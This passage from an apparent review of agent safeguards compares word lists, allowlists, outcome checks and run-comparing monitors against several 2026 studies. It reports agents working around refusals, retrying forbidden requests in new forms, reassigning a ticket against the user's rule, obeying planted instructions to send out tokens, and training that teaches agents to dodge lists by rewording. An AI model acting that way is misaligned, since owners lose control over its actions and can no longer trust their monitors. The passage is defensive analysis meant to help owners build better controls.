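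### Permitted steps, forbidden result

Harmless steps can add up to a forbidden result under permissions, as they can under a semantic filter. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) shows that a limit on the total is enough to prevent some of these results, but that no check that considers one run at a time can prevent others.

In the simpler case, a user lets an agent share a limited amount of calendar information. The agent shares a little at a time, and each disclosure is acceptable until the total passes the limit. With no guard, an agent using the open model Qwen3-30B exceeded the limit in 22 of 60 runs. A guard that compared each action with the user's purpose reduced this only to 20 of 60. A guard that kept a running total stopped all of them and blocked none of the 120 harmless runs. Another model, Gemma 4, never exceeded the limit even without a guard.

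*Deny Without Disabling* (2026) also found that reviewing the parts together helps. The study split forbidden material into pieces that each passed review, as they were designed to. Reviewing the pieces together cut the rate of forbidden results from 86.0% to zero without blocking any permitted work. However, when language models produced the material in a more ordinary workflow, the forbidden result appeared in only 3 of 60 cases.

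The harder case involves a scheduling assistant that is allowed to reveal when its user is free but not why the user is busy. If a busy slot is an ordinary meeting, the assistant offers slot 10. If that same slot is a confidential interview, and the rest of the week is unchanged, it offers slot 11. Either offer is acceptable by itself, but only the secret differs between the two weeks, so the assistant's choice depends on the secret and could reveal it.

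The rule against this compares two runs, *a* and *b*. If both have the same request and the same permitted information, then:

disclosure(*a*) = disclosure(*b*)

A single run always matches itself, so no run can break the rule on its own. A monitor that considers one run at a time and never raises a false alarm must therefore accept every run and so catch no violations, however intelligent it is.

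Pandey and colleagues tested this with nine language models, each of which reviewed the scheduling steps in 30 trials. Eight never objected, and the ninth objected in three trials, about as often as it objected to harmless runs. When the models saw both runs together, eight caught the problem in every trial and the other caught it in 17 of 30.

They also compared six existing protections based on their published designs, without running them. Asking a person to approve each tool call covered none of their eight kinds of failure, CaMeL covered five, and the two best designs covered seven, but none of the six protections covered the scheduling case.

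An owner can accept false alarms, compare runs as they happen, or audit them afterwards. The owner can also give the part of the system that writes the offer only the free and busy times. That part can't reveal a reason it never received, but it also can't use the reason to make a better suggestion. The proof establishes a gap in monitoring, but it doesn't show that agents commonly leak secrets this way. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed no such leak in 80 runs.

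### Effects that are hard to describe or undo

A check on the resulting state has to define success or failure correctly, and Boundary-Bench shows how easy it is to get that definition wrong. One task asked agents to build a database program and make it available. The original check covered only the place where an administrator would install the program, so all 36 runs failed at the strictest level. When Davidovich and colleagues extended the check to the agent's workspace, 80.6% of the same runs passed.

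The opposite error occurred in a task that asked agents to count the tokens in a dataset. The network policy blocked access to the dataset, but the check tested only whether the answer file contained the right number. Thirteen runs passed, perhaps because the models had memorised the number during training.

Checks on outcomes can therefore have false positives and false negatives, as word lists do. They work best when the effect is narrow and the host can observe all of it, as with Zhang and colleagues' invoice or Lian and colleagues' vendor folder.

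Some effects also can't wait for a check. A host can restore a deleted file from a copy, but it can't make somebody forget an email. For such actions, it has to intervene beforehand, either by withholding the ability or by examining the plan. Nikolaou and colleagues extend CaMeL to do the latter. Their system turns the planning model's program into a map of every path it could take, then tests the owner's rules on all of them before the agent calls any tool. For example, a security team might require approval before an agent disconnects a computer from the network:

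Always(disconnected(computer) ⇒ approved(computer))

CaMeL applies its own policies to one call at a time, so it would catch a missing approval only when the agent tried to disconnect the computer. The extension finds the faulty path at the start and returns it to the planning model, which can add the missing step. It can also require that something eventually happen, such as every incident ticket being closed. But it checks a description of the plan, not the resulting state, so any mistake in a tool's description carries over into the check. It also treats loops cautiously and may reject safe plans.

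### Penalties on side effects in training

Before language-model agents were common, researchers hoped to avoid listing harmful effects one by one. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) suggested penalising a robot for any change to its surroundings, which would protect Armstrong's vases without a rule for each colour.

The penalty has to compare the result with a baseline. If the baseline is the world as it was at the start, the agent has a reason to stop people from changing things. If it is the world as it would have been had the agent done nothing, the agent may undo its own good work. Krakovna and colleagues illustrated the second problem in 2018 with an agent that earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt, then puts it back so that it breaks, as it would have without the agent. They proposed penalising actions that make other states harder to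 reach, and measuring the loss at each step. Turner and colleagues instead penalised changes in an agent's ability to achieve other goals.

Researchers tested these ideas mainly in small simulated worlds, where software can measure such changes. A coding agent works in a far larger environment, and nearly everything useful it does changes something. Recent training reports, such as those for Qwen3-Coder-Next and MiMo-V2.6, describe blocking particular shortcuts instead. A general penalty on side effects still seems to be a research idea, and developers deal with the effects they can name and detect.

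## What are word lists still good for?

Outcome-based limits take work to set up because somebody has to build the isolated copy, label the data or describe the acceptable result. An owner can write a deny rule in a minute, and the host can apply it almost instantly. The rule achieves little if the agent takes another route, but some agents stop when a host or service refuses them.

### Fast, repeatable and easy to inspect

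Matching strings is much faster than calling a model. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) timed safety checks for agents that control simulated robots. A check that only matched strings and states added almost no time to an episode. A single call to a small specialised model added 0.12 to 0.60 seconds, and longer reasoning or a debate between models added 7.6 to 22.8 seconds.

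A word list also gives the same result for the same command every time, so an agent can't get a blocked command through by repeating it, as it sometimes might with a classifier.

Owners can also test fixed rules before relying on them. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, had a language model turn written customer-service policies into fixed rules on tool calls, then used ordinary software to find rules that couldn't work. One rule made the agent authenticate the customer before using any tool, including the tools needed for authentication. The software repaired or rejected 37% of the proposed rules for an airline and 13% of those for a shop. The researchers also replayed finished rules over records of earlier runs, which during development exposed a rule that would have refused 95.9% of the calls it covered in successful runs.

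Anyone with a log of an agent's past actions can run a word list over it to estimate the list's false positive rate. But the log can't show what the agent would have tried after a refusal, so this test is a poor guide to how well the list would work against an agent that adapts.

Lists should do best against accidents, because an agent that deletes the wrong folder by mistake will usually do it with an ordinary command. Claude Code has a fixed protection of this kind. According to Anthropic, no allow rule can approve a deletion that the host recognises as aimed at a critical path. Accidents are common enough to matter. In *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) confirmed 547 safety failures that users of coding tools had reported on GitHub, and 134 of them involved destructive operations. They didn't test whether a list would have prevented any of these. In 100 of the 547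 failures, the agent got past an access control, a denylist or some other permission limit, so such controls also fail in ordinary use.

A few effects can be produced by so few commands that a complete list is realistic. Chen and Lin's survey found that most real denylists are incomplete. They estimate that the average list would need 217 more commands to stop an agent from reading a file, but only three more to stop it from changing a file's permissions.

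Most of the rules owners want don't fit into a list. Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not deny*, examined the security rules in 481 public instruction files for Claude Code. Only about 4% to 16% of these rules had a matching built-in control, depending on how close the match had to be. A deny rule can enforce "never run npm publish", but no pattern can define what counts as a customer's secret.

### Four agents and one rules file

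Instruction files like these only advise the agent. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, November 2026) compared such a file with an enforced list. Four coding agents (Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI, and OpenCode running a DeepSeek model) worked on small programming projects. Each project had a 278-word rules file, a neutral file of about the same length, or no file. Dhuri switched off the agents' own permission prompts.

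The agents interpreted the rules file differently. Codex's score on hidden tests fell from 99.0% to 67.7% because it applied a rule about repeated requests to parts of the programs where the task didn't require it. The other three agents' scores changed by less than 2.5 points.

Three of the agents also faced four boundaries, each in five projects:

- **Refused route:** a service rejected the approved request, and the documentation described an older route marked "do not use".
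- **Destructive shortcut:** the agent's credential didn't work, but a more powerful one was in a nearby file, and the documentation described a destructive administrator's command.
- **Planted instruction:** text in the project or in a reply from the service told the agent to send its access token to another address.
- **Planted package:** a file recommended an invented software package.

For the first three, Dhuri placed a gate between the agent and the service, a lexical filter with no model in it. It compared each request with a fixed table, refused any that appeared there and logged the attempt.

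| Runs in which an agent tried to cross | Gate, no file | Gate, rules file | No gate, neutral file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused route | 1 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 1 of 15 |
| Destructive shortcut | 0 of 15 | 1 of 15 | 3 of 15 |
| Planted instruction | 2 of 15 | 1 of 15 | 3 of 15 |

With the gate in place, agents tried to cross a boundary in 5 of 90 runs, and the gate blocked all 11 of their requests. All five were among OpenCode's 30 runs, while Claude Code and Codex made no attempts in the other 60. In one run, OpenCode sent seven forbidden requests in different forms, and that kind of persistence defeats an incomplete list. This list was complete because Dhuri had built each boundary and knew what to block.

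On the refused route, all 15 runs without a file and 15 with the rules file stopped and reported the refusal, although one of the 30 also tried the old route once. Without the gate, 14 of 15 runs did the same. Because the refusal came from the service and the gate only guarded the detour, these runs are better evidence about how agents respond to a refusal than about how well a filter works.

The study can't show whether the rules file made agents more careful. Because of a mistake in Dhuri's script, every run with no file or with the rules file met the first three boundaries with the gate in place, so the two groups can't be compared without it. Each group also had only 15 runs, below the minimum of 20 that Dhuri had set in advance for drawing a conclusion.

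### Why did these agents stop?

These agents were much more obedient than those in some other studies. Lian and colleagues found that most models often got around a denial that came with recovery advice. The agents that Davidovich and colleagues tested routinely built workarounds for whatever the operating system blocked.

The text around the refusal probably explains much of the difference. Dhuri's agents received an explicit refusal and found the alternative marked "do not use", while agents in the other study received recovery advice that the alternative would work. Davidovich and colleagues' agents saw only ordinary system errors, which agents tend to treat as faults to fix.

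The models also differed. Claude Code ran Opus 5.5 and Codex ran GPT-6.1 Sol, both far stronger than the low-cost models that Lian and colleagues used. But strength doesn't fully explain the difference. A DeepSeek model was one of the two that best resisted the recovery advice in Lian and colleagues' study, yet the only agent that tried to cross behind the gate here also ran a DeepSeek model. Dhuri couldn't tell whether OpenCode's behaviour came from the model or from the host.

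### Censorship as friction

A block can be useful even if people can get past it, as the political scientist Margaret Roberts argues about censorship in China. New Books Network's summary of her book *Censored* describes three methods of censorship: fear threatens punishment, flooding buries information under other material, and friction makes information slower or more expensive to reach.

Friction makes information harder to reach without blocking it. According to Stanford APARC's *China’s Great Firewall Is Built on Friction-based Censorship, Says Margaret Roberts*, it "nudges — but does not force" most users away. People can get around China's internet controls with a virtual private network, but relatively few do. In Asia Experts Forum's *Molly Roberts on Censored*, Roberts says that friction still lets people reach information they "really want" but discourages most others.

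A word list has a similar effect on agents. If a list blocks 90% of attempts, the earlier formula for agents that may stop implies that one that retries after 10% of refusals eventually gets through 11% of the time, so the list stops it almost as often as it blocks a single attempt. An agent that retries after 90% of refusals eventually gets through 53% of the time.

The comparison with people fails because a busy person may not think a banned page is worth ten minutes, while an agent can try again in a few seconds unless the host ends the session.

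Friction works on people partly because they can easily explain away small inconveniences. Roberts warns in *China is weaponizing online distraction* (The Monkey Cage, 2018) that obvious censorship can draw attention to the banned material and encourage people to get around the block. The advice for agents is nearly the opposite, because an agent is likely to work around a block that looks like a fault. The host should therefore state plainly that a policy forbids the result.

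An agent acts like the casual user when it can report failure and stop, when the refusal is clear, and when a permitted action would work nearly as well. It acts like the determined user when only the forbidden effect will complete the task, when it was trained to complete tasks by any means, or when it is following instructions planted by an attacker.

The same agent can follow a rule early in a session and break it later. In an example from *ScopeBench* (2026), whose tasks can't be completed without breaking a rule, the user asked an agent to check a reported security flaw without changing who owned any ticket. The agent tried the permitted methods, failed, and only then reassigned the ticket to itself. This single run doesn't show how often agents do this, but if the agent's owner had watched only the early steps, they would have thought it was obedient.

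A word list can't slow down an agent whose actions it never blocks. The agents that copied a customer file when the rule covered only moving it were neither casual nor determined, because they never got a refusal to respond to.

### Denylist or allowlist?

Every list has gaps, but gaps in an allowlist are easier to notice. If a command is missing from an allowlist, the host blocks it, the work stops and somebody complains, so allowlists tend to improve with use. An agent can use a command that was left off a denylist, perhaps without anyone noticing, so that gap may be discovered only after some damage.

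Denylists also have gaps that the people who write them leave on purpose. Chen and Lin found that commands with several uses got past more than twice as many lists as commands with only one. They suggest that list writers leave off the commands with several uses because people need them for harmless work.

The usual compromise is a narrow allowlist with a few exceptions. In one of GitHub's examples, Copilot may run every command of the version-control program git except the one that publishes changes. GitHub also lets owners hide a tool from the model, so the agent doesn't waste attempts on it and gets no refusal to work around.

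Tighter permissions prevent agents from doing some legitimate work. In simulated banking tasks with planted instructions, Yu, Kim and Choi compared their fixed rules with Progent, which writes a new allowlist for each request. The agent used the same small open model throughout.

| Defence | Successful attacks | Success on ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.5% | 79.2% |
| Progent | 5.6% | 62.5% |
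| Fixed rules | 0.0% | 70.8% |

Progent's loss of 16.7 points is much larger than the loss its developers reported with GPT-4o, perhaps because a weaker model wrote the allowlists. There were only 16 ordinary tasks, too few to establish that the fixed rules lose fewer points than Progent.

One task shows where the losses come from. A user asked the agent to pay a bill, and the account number appeared only in the bill. Progent couldn't restrict the payment to the right account because the user hadn't named it, so an attacker could substitute another account number. The fixed rules allowed payments only to accounts that the user had named or paid before, so they blocked payment to the attacker but also blocked payment of the real bill.

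An allowlist loses most of its value if it includes even one very general tool, which is why Claude Code's auto mode suspends broad allow rules. Anthropic acknowledges that "any list will inevitably be incomplete", and Chen and Lin found that auto mode did not cover a standard text-processing program that could run arbitrary commands.

Even a narrow permission can allow actions it should block. The rules tested in *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) allowed all 14 legitimate actions and blocked all 6 forbidden ones, but missed both cases that the researchers had designed to get past them. One was a request to send a sensitive line of text to a permitted address, which the rule missed because it checked only the address.

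### A match as a reason to look

A host can send actions that match a word list for review instead of refusing them all. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) describes a filter with four verdicts: allow, warn, block and review. A review verdict sends the action to a person or a second check. This suits words that often appear in harmless commands, because a false positive takes up a reviewer's time but doesn't stop the work.

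Whether a match is worth reviewing depends on how much more often forbidden actions match than permitted ones do. If *b* is the share of all actions that are forbidden, *t* the share of forbidden actions that match and *f* the false positive rate, the share of matches that are forbidden is:

*bt* / (*bt* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

Suppose 100 of an agent's 10,000 actions are forbidden and 5% of the permitted ones match the word list. The agent then learns during training to produce the same forbidden effects using different words.

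| Forbidden actions that match | Total matches | Share of matches that are forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 575 | 14% |
| 20% | 515 | 4% |
| 5% | 500 | 1% |
| 1% | 496 | 0.2% |

At first, about one match in seven is a forbidden action. By the third row, a reviewer who reads the matches finds forbidden actions no more often than one who reads actions at random, and in the last row a match is mild evidence that an action is harmless. The number of matches has fallen by 14%, which could be mistaken for better behaviour, but the agent still takes 100 forbidden actions.

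The best evidence that training can do this comes from models' written reasoning. In Google's accident with Gemini, for example, the model mentioned shortcuts less often but didn't take them less often. An agent on a real system must also find another command that works, so the signal may fade more slowly. To preserve it, developers can avoid using matches in the training reward or to choose between versions of the agent. If the filter only logs matches, the agent also has no refusals to learn from during the session, but the matched actions go through.

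Some signals are weak even before any training. Dhuri's pattern search of the agents' final messages found only 7 of the 28 in which an agent had asked for confirmation before a destructive step, and 16 of the 27 that had warned about the planted instruction. Dhuri's automatic checks for bugs raised 31 alarms, all of them false. Because patterns can miss so many cases, reviewers should also read a random sample of the actions that didn't match.

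### When to rely on a list

A word list is a reasonable first layer when mistakes are easy to undo, or when the agent has a few narrow tools and the owner can check every use of them. It is also reasonable against accidental mistakes in a shell, if something else protects whatever the owner must not lose. The agent should be able to stop and report a refusal without penalty, and the refusal message should state the policy without suggesting a way around it.

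*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) recommends that a mechanical rejection, such as a match on the list, override a model's approval, but never the reverse. The absence of a match should likewise never count as approval. In a second paper on Yang's system, also titled *AgentTrust* (2026), the rules alone missed 6.1% of the dangerous actions in a test of 630 actions. Adding a model cut this to 0.9% without raising the false positive rate of 2.1%. On attacks whose danger lay mainly in their meaning, the rules were right only 48.1% of the time, while four models were right 84% to 85% of the time.

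If an agent has a shell or another general tool, its owner should not rely on a word list to prevent irreversible or very expensive effects. A list also should not be the main defence against planted instructions, against an agent whose training rewarded it for getting past the same list, or against many sessions that can each try again. It is unsuited to enforcing any rule that depends on what data means or why the agent wants it.
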